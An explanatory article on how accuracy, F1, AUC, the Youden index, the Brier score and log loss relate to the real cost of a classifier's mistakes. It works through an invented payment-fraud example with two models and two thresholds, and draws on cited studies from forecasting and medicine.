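# Are Accuracy, AUC and F1 Good Proxies for the Value of Machine Learning in Industry?

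## What do accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, F1 and AUC measure?

Machine learning makes software from examples. To detect fraudulent payments, an engineer can give a program a large file of past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, instead of writing rules. The program adjusts its settings until its outputs fit the labels, and the result is called a model. Banks use such models to stop suspicious payments, factories to reject faulty parts, and hospitals to decide who needs a scan.

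Before a model is put to use, its builders usually test it on stored cases that were not used in training and count its mistakes. Accuracy, F1 and AUC are among the best-known ways to summarize the results in a single number. They are called offline metrics because the builders compute them before the model is in use. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) criticize how often assessment is reduced to a few of these scores. The company paying for the model is instead interested in smaller losses, fewer hours of manual checking and customers who stay. The metric is therefore a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to get. People have debated how good such proxies are since at least 1884, when the debate was about tornado predictions.

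### Scores, thresholds and four counts

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes. The "positive" class is the one its users are looking for, such as fraud, spam or disease, and the "negative" class is everything else. Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Changing the threshold can change how the same model classifies a case. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

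An invented company handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The prevalence, or share of positives (here, frauds) among all cases, is 1%. The company has two models, A and B, and tries each at a high threshold ("strict") and a low one ("loose"). It can also use no model and flag nothing. Under each of these five options, every payment falls into one of four categories: a true positive (TP) is a fraud that the company flags, a false positive (FP) is an honest payment that it flags, a false negative (FN) is a fraud that it doesn't flag, and a true negative (TN) is an honest payment that it doesn't flag.

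| | Flag nothing | A strict | B strict | A loose | B loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (TP) | 0 | 50 | 65 | 95 | 85 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 99 | 99 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Frauds missed (FN) | 100 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Honest payments left alone (TN) | 9,900 | 9,801 | 9,801 | 7,920 | 7,920 |

Lowering a threshold can only add flags. For Model A, it raises the number of frauds caught from 50 to 95 and the number of false alarms from 99 to 1,980. All the metrics that follow summarize these counts.

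### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$$

A strict gets 50 + 9,801 payments right, or 98.51%. Flagging nothing gets 9,900 right, or 99.00%, the best accuracy of the five. A rule that flags nothing is wrong only about the frauds, so its accuracy is one minus the prevalence, which is very hard to beat when prevalence is low. Google uses the same 1% case in its online machine learning course and calls the always-negative model useless, but still accepts accuracy as a coarse measure of quality when the two classes are about the same size.

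When an event is rare, a forecaster can achieve high accuracy without any skill at predicting it. In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the figures. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28 of those 100 forecasts, and another 23 occurred without being forecast, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

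### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

The obvious repair is to look at the two classes separately. Sensitivity, which machine learning papers usually call recall, is the share of actual positives that the model flags. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves alone:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{Specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

One minus the specificity is the false positive rate, the share of honest payments that are flagged. A strict has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, while A loose has 95% and 80%. A model that flags nothing has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity, so reporting both measures reveals a failure that accuracy can hide. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a similar solution in November 1884, which was to subtract the false positive rate from the sensitivity. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 on Peirce's measure,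 and a forecaster who never predicts tornadoes scores 0.

Sensitivity and specificity both start from the truth and ask what the model did. The clerk who has to ring up the customers behind the flagged payments starts from the other end. She has a list of flags and wants to know how many are real. That is precision:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

With A strict, 50 of 149 calls (33.6%) reach an actual fraud. With A loose, 95 of 2,075 calls do (4.6%), or about one in twenty-two.

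Precision depends directly on prevalence, unlike the other two. Suppose fraud became ten times as common, with 1,000 frauds among the 10,000 payments, and A strict still flagged half of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. It would now catch 500 frauds with 90 false alarms, so its precision would be 84.7% even though the model had not changed. A precision figure is therefore a poor guide to precision at another company, or on ordinary payments if it comes from a test file with extra frauds added.

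### F1

Since a low threshold buys sensitivity at the price of precision, people often want one figure for the two together. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=2\cdot\frac{\text{Precision}\cdot\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so A loose has an F1 of only 0.087, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.50. A strict scores 0.402 and B strict scores 0.492, the highest of the five options. Flagging nothing has undefined precision (zero divided by zero), but its F1 is 0 by the right-hand form of the formula.

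F1 leaves out true negatives. If we add 90,000 honest payments to the example and the model correctly flags none of them, A strict's accuracy rises from 98.51% to 99.85% while its F1 stays at 0.402. Google's course describes F1 as preferable to accuracy when one class is rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide that sorts 32 performance measures into five families, calls the omission of true negatives an important flaw for clinical decision tools. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because true negatives matter more in some applications than in others. Nobody cares how many irrelevant pages a search engine correctly left out, but a healthy patient whom a clinical model correctly leaves alone has avoided a treatment, and a measure should count that benefit. The payment company is somewhere in between.

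### The ROC curve and AUC

The measures so far describe a model at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Model A's curve starts at the corner where it flags nothing, passes through 50% sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate and 95% sensitivity at a 20% false positive rate, and ends at the corner where it flags everything. A model that guesses at random produces the diagonal between the corners.

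AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for a model that separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 for random guessing. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, an interpretation that Hanley and McNeil (1982) brought to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. One can compute it by pairing every positive with every negative, assigning each pair 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averaging.

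In the payment example, model A's two thresholds split the payments into three grades of suspicion. The top grade holds 50 frauds and 99 honest payments, the middle one 45 and 1,881, and the bottom one 5 and 7,920. Pairing each of the 100 frauds with each of the 9,900 honest payments gives 990,000 pairs. The fraud is in the higher grade in 846,450 of them, and the two payments share a grade in another 129,195, which count half. The total is 911,047.5 out of 990,000, or 0.920, which equals the area under A's curve when its points are joined by straight lines. The same calculation gives 0.886 for model B.

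Joining the points of an ROC curve with straight lines slightly understates the area when there are only a few grades. Hanley and McNeil had one reader rate 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, and fitting a smooth curve to the same data gave 0.911. The gap is smaller than the standard error they calculated for a sample of that size, about 0.03. When two models differ only in the second decimal on a small test set, the difference may likewise be sampling error.

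AUC depends only on how a model orders its scores, not on the threshold, so A strict and A loose have the same AUC. The ROC curve does not determine which threshold to use, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out. Google recommends AUC for comparing two models when the classes are roughly balanced. For rare positives, it suggests the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Papers sometimes call the area under that curve AUC as well. People disagree about whether the model with the larger ROC area is the better one to have, as discussed later using models A and B.

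### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and scores that look like probabilities may not be calibrated. Among the payments that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.3, about 30% turn out to be fraudulent. In model A's top grade, 50 of 149 payments are fraudulent, so a calibrated score for that grade would be 0.336. Calibrated scores for the middle and bottom grades would be 0.023 and 0.0006.

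If those three scores were replaced with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their order would not change, so AUC would stay at 0.920. The counts in the table would also stay the same if the thresholds moved with the scores. But reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud would be badly wrong. If the company instead kept the calibrated scores and used a threshold of 0.5, which may look natural, it would flag no payments.

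The medical guide reports that studies publish calibration less often than ranking measures such as AUC. It repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of prediction, because doctors who act on miscalibrated risk estimates systematically treat too many patients or too few. Liu and colleagues cite work by Guo and others on modern neural networks, which can be very accurate and still far too confident.

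### Five options, several winners

| | Flag nothing | A strict | B strict | A loose | B loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **99.00%** | 98.51% | 98.66% | 80.15% | 80.05% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0% | 50% | 65% | **95%** | 85% |
| Specificity | **100%** | 99% | 99% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 33.6% | **39.6%** | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.402 | **0.492** | 0.087 | 0.079 |
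| AUC of the model | 0.500 | **0.920** | 0.886 | **0.920** | 0.886 |

Model B at the strict threshold, model A at the loose threshold, and flagging nothing each score best in at least one of the first five rows. Model A has the highest AUC at either threshold. (The 0.500 is the AUC of a model that gives every payment the same score.) Liu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is to be expected, because each formula penalises errors differently, so one set of predictions can look excellent by one metric and inadequate by another. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, note that changing the metric often changes which classifier ranks first, and that researchers don't agree on which metric to use.

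### Value, and what a proxy is for

The value of a deployed system is the difference it makes to outcomes someone cares about, compared with what would happen without it. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is the extra benefit decision makers get from using it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, gives two examples of how quality and value can differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. A forecast of scattered thunderstorms that puts each storm in slightly the wrong place scores poorly on standard measures but can still give a forecaster what they need to warn the public.

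A model's value depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a strict model catches 50 frauds. If the company's existing rules already stop 40 of those, the model adds only 10. No metric in the table would show this, because they all compare the model's predictions with the true outcomes, not with the results of the company's present practice.

Whether a metric such as F1 is an adequate proxy for value depends on how people use it, and they use metrics for at least three purposes with quite different requirements.

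One use of a metric is to choose between models. For this, the metric only has to put the models in the right order, and the size of the number can be meaningless. But AUC ranks model A above model B, while F1, with each model at its better threshold, ranks B above A. For any one company, at most one of these rankings can match the models' order by value.

Deciding whether to deploy a model is harder, since the best candidate may still be worse than what the company does now. For this decision, the level of the score has to mean something. Google's *Measuring success* says that whether a model is ready at a certain AUC or F1 depends on the problem and on the quality needed to move a business metric, an outcome the organisation tracks for its own sake, such as revenue. It advises optimising one metric and setting a minimum for another. In its fraud example, the team maximises recall while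 keeping precision above a floor. For the payment company, a floor of 30% precision leaves A strict and B strict, and B strict has the higher recall. A floor of 4.5% also admits A loose, which has much higher recall. The procedure is sensible, but the choice of model depends on the floor, which the metrics do not supply. Google then advises deploying the model to about 1% of users and watching the business metric itself.

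The last job of a metric is to steer research. Thousands of research groups need a common, easy way to tell whether a new method improves on an old one, and no single company's costs can provide that. A metric does this job adequately if the methods that raise it tend, over many problems and years, to be the ones that turn out useful, even if it is wrong in many individual cases. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with practitioners about AI benchmarks (shared tests on which developers compare models), similarly concludes that benchmark scores can mark relative progress, especially in academia, but that most offer limited help with practical deployment decisions. People who disagree about whether AUC is a good metric may well be judging it for different jobs.

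The payment company faces the second job, and flagging nothing, B strict and A loose are each best on some measure in the table. Switching from B strict to A loose would catch 30 more frauds but bother 1,881 more honest customers. The company still has to choose among the five.

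## What does each metric assume about the cost of mistakes?

The payment company can choose among its five options by putting a price on its mistakes. Suppose a missed fraud costs 1,000 euros and a false alarm costs 20, for a phone call and an irritated customer. B strict misses 35 frauds and raises 99 false alarms, so its mistakes cost 35 × 1,000 + 99 × 20 = 36,980 euros. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a company that sends a text message instead of calling and pays only 5 euros per false alarm.

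| Cost of mistakes (euros) | Flag nothing | A strict | B strict | A loose | B loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm costs 20 | 100,000 | 51,980 | **36,980** | 44,600 | 54,600 |
| False alarm costs 5 | 100,000 | 50,495 | 35,495 | **14,900** | 24,900 |

If a false alarm costs 20 euros, the company should buy model B and run it strictly. If it costs 5 euros, the company should buy model A and run it loosely, for a total cost of 14,900 euros compared with 24,900 for B at its best. The break-even point is just under 16 euros. Accuracy and F1 are the same in both rows because the models and the payments are the same. F1 is highest for model B run strictly, and accuracy is highest for flagging nothing, which is the most expensive option in both rows.

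Any formula that combines misses and false alarms into one number has to weigh one against the other. The weights imply how costly a miss is relative to a false alarm, whether or not the person who picked the metric intended this, and for most metrics we can work out that relative cost.

### The cost matrix and the best threshold

A cost matrix lists what a decision costs in each of the four possible outcomes. The phone call costs 20 euros whether the payment turns out to be fraudulent or honest, so the company's matrix could look like this:

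| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Company flags it | 20 | 20 |
| Company lets it through | 1,020 | 0 |

The 1,000 euros used above is the difference between the two entries in the first column, which is how much more the company loses by missing a fraud than by catching it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout and traces it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. In that setting, protecting against a storm costs the same whether or not the storm arrives, and failing to protect costs more if it does.

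Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to predict whichever class has the lower expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $C_{FN}$ the extra cost of missing a fraud rather than catching it, and $C_{FP}$ the extra cost of flagging an honest payment rather than leaving it alone. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

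$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the cost ratio. With the phone call it is 20/1,020, or 0.0196, so the company should flag any payment with more than about a 2% chance of being fraudulent. With the text message it is 5/1,005, or 0.005. A calibrated model's score is $p$, so its best threshold is the cost ratio. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated score already reflects it.

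The rule finds the right thresholds in the example without trial and error. Model A's three grades have calibrated scores of 0.336, 0.023 and 0.0006. The first two exceed 0.0196, so the company flags the top two grades (A loose). Model B's scores are 0.396, 0.011 and 0.002, so the company flags only the top grade (B strict). If each false alarm cost 5 euros, B's middle grade would also be worth flagging.

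The same rule can lose a lot of money if the scores are badly calibrated. If model A labelled its grades 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.0196 would flag every payment and cost 198,000 euros, nearly twice the loss from having no model. However, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that scores don't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as cases scoring above the threshold have a true risk above it and cases scoring below have a true risk below it.

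If each type of mistake has a fixed cost, the total cost is $C_{FN}\cdot FN + C_{FP}\cdot FP$ plus an amount that would be spent even with a perfect classifier. The table leaves out this amount, which here is 2,000 euros for calls about the 100 real frauds. Lombardo and colleagues add that a mistake must cost more than the correct decision on the same case, or the cost matrix makes no economic sense. A harder problem is that frauds differ in size, so using one cost for every missed fraud is a simplification.

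### Accuracy

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each. If both cost the same, the total cost is that cost multiplied by the number of mistakes, so the most accurate option is also the cheapest. The cost ratio is then one half, so the best threshold for a calibrated model is 0.5.

If both kinds of mistake cost the payment company the same, each call to an honest customer would cost it 1,000 euros. Flagging nothing would then be the cheapest of the five options, and it would stay the cheapest until the cost of a false alarm fell to about 657 euros. The accuracy table is therefore a good guide only for a company that puts an unusually high cost on false alarms.

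This problem can arise even when the event is common. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of patients whose symptoms each indicate a 45% to 49% risk of being sick. Since every risk is below 50%, declaring everyone healthy minimises errors. That is right more than half the time but finds none of the sick patients.

The equal-cost assumption also has odd consequences when treatment harms the people it helps. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction and a missed cancer can kill. Men with cancer also suffer the side effects of treatment, so the net harm of missing a cancer is the harm of death minus the harm of treatment. This equals the harm of treating a healthy man only if the side effects are half as bad as death. Few patients would choose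 that ratio, and different patients would choose different ones.

Even so, accuracy is the usual choice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, accuracy appeared in more than half of the binary classification papers.

Accuracy can be defended without assuming equal costs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows that if a classifier's threshold stays fixed while the cost ratio varies, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected cost equals the error rate, because the average cost ratio is one half. Accuracy could therefore be a reasonable measure for a product with a built-in threshold that goes to many customers with unknown and very different costs. But the argument depends on the even spread, which for fraud would mean that a false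 alarm costs more than a missed fraud half the time.

### Sensitivity plus specificity

The Youden index, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is the same measure that Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. It looks even-handed because each class contributes one rate, and *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes Youden's own statement that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

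It usually does nothing of the kind. In the payment example, one more missed fraud lowers sensitivity by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,900. A miss therefore counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. In general, the cost ratio implied by the index is equal to the prevalence:

$$\frac{1/\text{negatives}}{1/\text{negatives}+1/\text{positives}}=\frac{\text{positives}}{\text{positives}+\text{negatives}}$$

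Smits gets the same result, expressed as a miss's share of the combined weight of the two errors, which is one minus the prevalence. If a quarter of patients are sick, the index weights a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. If three quarters are sick, it weights a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. In Smits's fictitious example, a test has three possible thresholds and the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, so the index picks the same threshold in both. A decision maker who always regarded the two errors as equally bad would pick a different threshold for each population. Smits doubts that anyone's values shift with prevalence in this way. An oncologist wouldn't consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women because more men have the disease.

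Smits objects to using the index by default but accepts that it sometimes suits a health system. When few of the people screened are sick, a false alarm leads at worst to a visit to the doctor, so it makes sense to weight misses heavily. Where most people tested are sick, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so false alarms deserve the greater weight.

For the payment company, the index implies that a false alarm costs 1,000/99, or 10.10 euros. It ranks A loose first at 0.75, followed by B loose (0.65), B strict (0.64) and A strict (0.49). A loose is the best choice for the company that sends texts, but not for the one that makes calls. Balancing the test data introduces the same weighting. When a test file has equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a team that reports accuracy on such a file gives a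 real-world miss the same weight as 99 false alarms.

Even when a model has high sensitivity and specificity, whether it is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity in a setting where one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. They calculate that 91% of its flags would be false, and say this could be disastrously poor. In 100,000 transactions, the detector would catch 99 frauds and raise 999 false alarms, or about ten per fraud caught. A company that loses 50 times as much on a missed fraud as on a false alarm would be better off using the detector, while one that loses only five times as much would be better off without it.

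### F1

The price inside F1 changes with the model. To see why, write F1 as twice the true positives divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of actual positives:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{(TP+FP)+(TP+FN)}$$

Flagging one more payment always adds 1 to the denominator of F1. If the payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent, it adds $2p$ to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if $2p$ exceeds the current F1, just as a student's average mark rises only if the next mark is above it. To maximize F1, someone working down a list of payments from the most to the least suspicious should stop when $p$ falls to half the F1 reached so far. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for a calibrated model, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the model can achieve.

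A threshold $t$ makes sense if a miss is as bad as $(1-t)/t$ false alarms. If a model's best F1 is 0.8, the threshold that maximizes F1 is 0.4, which implies that a miss is as bad as 1.5 false alarms. If its best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and a miss is as bad as 9. The implied ratio changes with the quality of the model, even when the company's losses stay the same. In the payment example, maximizing F1 implies that a miss is as bad as 3.98 false alarms for model A and 3.06 for model B, while the company's own figure is 50 or 200.

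Lipton and colleagues show that maximising F1 has some strange consequences. Whether to flag a payment with a 10% risk depends on the other payments in the batch. Maximising F1 means flagging it if it is the riskiest, but not if many others have a 50% risk, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. If a model gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. For the payment company, this would give an F1 of 0.02, compared with 0 for flagging nothing, but at 20 euros a call it would cost nearly twice as much.

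They saw this behaviour when they trained a system to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. They set the thresholds to maximise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each term. The system then attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. Its best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.00047, which implies that one missed platypus article counts as much as about 4,300 wrong tags. For "Humans", with a best F1 of 0.916, one missed article counts as much as 1.2 wrong tags.

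Hand and Christen (2018) make a related criticism in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*. Record linkage means finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. They show that F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also an ordinary weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the method under evaluation. The weight on recall is the number of actual positives divided by the sum of actual positives and flagged cases. It is 100/249, or 40%, for A strict and 100/2,175, or under 5%, for A loose. Hand and Christen call this a major conceptual weakness because the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user.

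Choosing a test by F1 can do serious damage in medicine, where a false alarm is often much less harmful than a miss. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares four hypothetical cancer tests at a prevalence of 20%, for doctors who would accept at most 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer. A doctor whose limit is 10 considers a missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. Among 10,000 patients, a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 800 cancers and causes 800 unnecessary biopsies, which for this doctor is as much harm as 8,000 unnecessary biopsies. A test with 99% sensitivity and 47% specificity misses 20 cancers and causes 4,240 unnecessary biopsies, equivalent to 4,420. The first test does more harm but has the higher F1, 0.60 against 0.48.

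The general version of F1, $F_\beta$, has a setting $\beta$ that gives recall more weight when it is above 1, but the best threshold still depends on how good the model is. By the same reasoning as before, that threshold is $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. In Assel and Vickers's example, $F_3$ puts the four tests in the right order at 20% prevalence, but it ranks the wrong test first at 12.5% for doctors who would accept ten biopsies per cancer. Few people use the setting in practice. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 records for "F1 score" in the medical database PubMed and 88 for "F2 score".

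Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), two of whom have also criticized F1, argue in *F\** that ignoring true negatives can be appropriate in fraud detection. The cost formula supports them, since it also includes only misses and false alarms. They propose rescaling F1 to $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which ranks models in the same order and is easier to interpret. For B strict it is 65/199, because 199 payments were fraudulent, flagged or both, and 65 of those were frauds the company caught. Assel and Vickers are not convinced that such a fraction helps a doctor. It is still useful because its inverse, 199/65 = 3.06, is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss under F1.

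F1 can also be a sound guide to cost over a limited range. Each model's best F1 implies a value for a miss, measured in false alarms. The model with the higher best F1 is guaranteed to cost less at both models' implied values and at every value in between. For A and B, this range runs from 3.06 to 3.98 false alarms. B happens to cost less well beyond that range, up to about 63, so F1 picked the right model when a miss was worth 50 false alarms and the wrong one when it was worth 200.

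### The Brier score and log loss

Often nobody knows the cost ratio when choosing a model, or several customers with different costs will use the model. A natural response is to average the cost over many cost ratios, as two older measures of probability forecasts do. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a fraud as 1 and an honest payment as 0. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both.

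A single payment is enough to show the connection for the Brier score. Let the model's score be $s$ and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$, which makes $c$ the cost ratio. The company uses $c$ as its threshold. If the payment is honest, the company wrongly flags it whenever $c$ is below $s$. If it is fraudulent, the company misses it whenever $c$ is above $s$. When every $c$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average costs are

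$$\int_0^s c\,dc=\frac{s^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}$$

The squared errors are $s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$, so the Brier score is twice the average cost. For example, an honest payment with a score of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the Brier total and costs 0.045 on average. The factor of 2 depends only on how the costs are scaled. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the two costs add up to 2, so the Brier score equals the average cost. Flores and colleagues make them add up to 1 and state the theorem without the 2, although the proof in their appendix produces it. Models rank the same under both scalings.

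This derivation assumes that the company acts as though the scores were calibrated, whether or not they are, so the Brier score includes the losses from trusting a bad probability.

Log loss also averages the cost over all cost ratios, but with weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows as $c$ approaches 0 or 1. (For an honest payment, the integral is $\int_0^s \frac{dc}{1-c}=-\ln(1-s)$, which is the log loss.) It therefore gives more weight to situations where one mistake is far worse than the other. The range of cost ratios from 0.005 to 0.02, where the payment company's costs lie, has about as much weight in log loss as the whole range from 0.2 to 0.5, but it has 1.5% of the total weight in the Brier score.

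If each model gives every payment the calibrated score for its grade, model B is better than model A on both Brier score (0.0074 against 0.0082) and log loss (0.0330 against 0.0350). The text-message company would still save 10,000 euros by choosing A, because both metrics average over many cost ratios that it will never face.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the forecast that rules out the disease scores better. That ranking is correct if cost ratios are spread evenly, because the 25% forecast leads to needless treatment at cost ratios from 0.1 to 0.25, while the 0% forecast leads to missed treatment over a narrower range, from 0 to 0.1. But a doctor with a cost ratio of 0.02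 should treat this patient, and would do so only with the 25% forecast.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found that the Brier score's rankings conflicted with the tests' clinical usefulness in four common scenarios. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but attribute the problem to the range of cost ratios that the score averages over, and propose averaging only over plausible ones.

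### When a better score means a lower cost

The table compares these prices and, in the third column, converts each one into euros, assuming that a missed fraud costs €1,000.

| | False alarms that equal one miss | Price of a false alarm (euros) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1,000 | Flag nothing |
| F1 | 3.98 for A, 3.06 for B | 251 for A, 327 for B | B strict |
| Youden index | 99 | 10.10 | A loose |
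| Brier score | All values, cost ratios weighted evenly | All values | Model B |
| Log loss | All values, extreme cost ratios weighted more | All values | Model B |
| Company that calls | 50 | 20 | B strict |
| Company that texts | 200 | 5 | A loose |

Sometimes the ranking of two models doesn't depend on the price of each kind of mistake. B strict raises the same number of false alarms as A strict and misses fewer frauds, so it costs less whatever the prices are, and accuracy, F1 and the Youden index all rank it higher. The metrics also agree when the number of flags is fixed, as when clerks have time for exactly 150 calls a day. Each extra fraud among those 150 means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the model that finds more frauds has better precision, recall, accuracy and F1, and a lower cost. Flores and colleagues prove the equivalent result for precision and recall on a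 list of fixed length. Many fraud teams and inspection departments probably work roughly like this, and for them the choice among these metrics matters much less than the critics suggest.

When one model misses less and the other raises fewer false alarms, the better choice depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth. A metric picks the right option if the figure it assumes is on the same side of the break-even point as the company's, regardless of how close the two figures are. Among the options in the example, A loose overtakes B strict when a miss is worth about 63 false alarms. The company that calls has a figure of 50, so B strict is better for it. The Youden index assumes 99, about twice the company's figure, and wrongly picks A loose. F1 assumes a figure that is too low by a factor of more than twelve, but it still picks B strict.

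The Brier score and log loss rank models in the same order as their costs if one model costs less at every cost ratio, or if users' costs follow the distribution each average assumes. AUC is harder to relate to costs because it doesn't involve a threshold, and people still dispute what it implies about them.

The company does not need to know its exact costs, although people often say they use these metrics because the true costs are unknown. Smits notes that a rough idea of which error is worse can be enough, and in this example the company only has to decide whether a false alarm costs it more or less than 16 euros.

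## Does a higher AUC mean a more valuable model?

Model A has an AUC of 0.920 and model B has 0.886. The company that texts its customers should buy A, but the company that phones them should buy B. Because AUC ranks A first for both companies, choosing by AUC must lead one of them to the wrong model.

### When one curve lies above the other

AUC ranks two models correctly for every company when one model's ROC curve lies on or above the other's at every false positive rate. Suppose model X has the higher curve and model Y the lower. For any threshold a company uses with Y, it can choose one for X, or switch at random between two, that raises the same number of false alarms and misses no more frauds. X therefore costs no more than Y, whatever each mistake costs and however common fraud is, and its AUC is at least as high. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand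 and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) describes this as the intuitive motivation for AUC.

The guarantee holds only if the company sets a suitable threshold for each model. If X's scores are badly calibrated and the company flags everything above 2% without checking, X can still cost more than Y. A larger area alone is also not enough for the guarantee, because the curve may not be higher everywhere.

### When the curves cross

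Model B catches more frauds than model A at a false positive rate of 1%, but A catches more at 20%. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at a false positive rate of 12.4%, where both models catch 77% of frauds. We can see where A's lead in AUC comes from by splitting the area under each curve at a false positive rate of 20%.

| False positive rate | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
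|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 0.140 | **0.146** |
| 20% to 100% | **0.780** | 0.740 |
| Whole curve (AUC) | **0.920** | 0.886 |

A has the higher AUC only because of thresholds at which the company would flag more than a fifth of its honest customers. Using A at those thresholds would be worthwhile only if a missed fraud were worse than 1,584 false alarms, but it is as bad as 50 for one company and 200 for the other. AUC ranks the models correctly for the text-message company, but largely because of a part of the curve that the company would never use.

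The ROC plot can show which point is cheapest. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, explains that points with equal cost lie on parallel straight lines. The slope of those lines is

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\times\frac{\text{negatives}}{\text{positives}}$$

The slope is 20/1,000 × 99 = 1.98 for the company that phones and 0.495 for the company that texts. Each company can slide a line with its slope down from the top left corner until it touches a curve. The phoning company's line first touches B strict, and the texting company's line first touches A loose.

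The convex hull of the two curves, the line a rubber band would make if stretched over the top of them, runs straight from B strict to A loose. A strict and B loose are both below the hull, and points below it are never cheapest at any cost or prevalence. A company that expects its costs to change could sensibly keep both models and switch between them.

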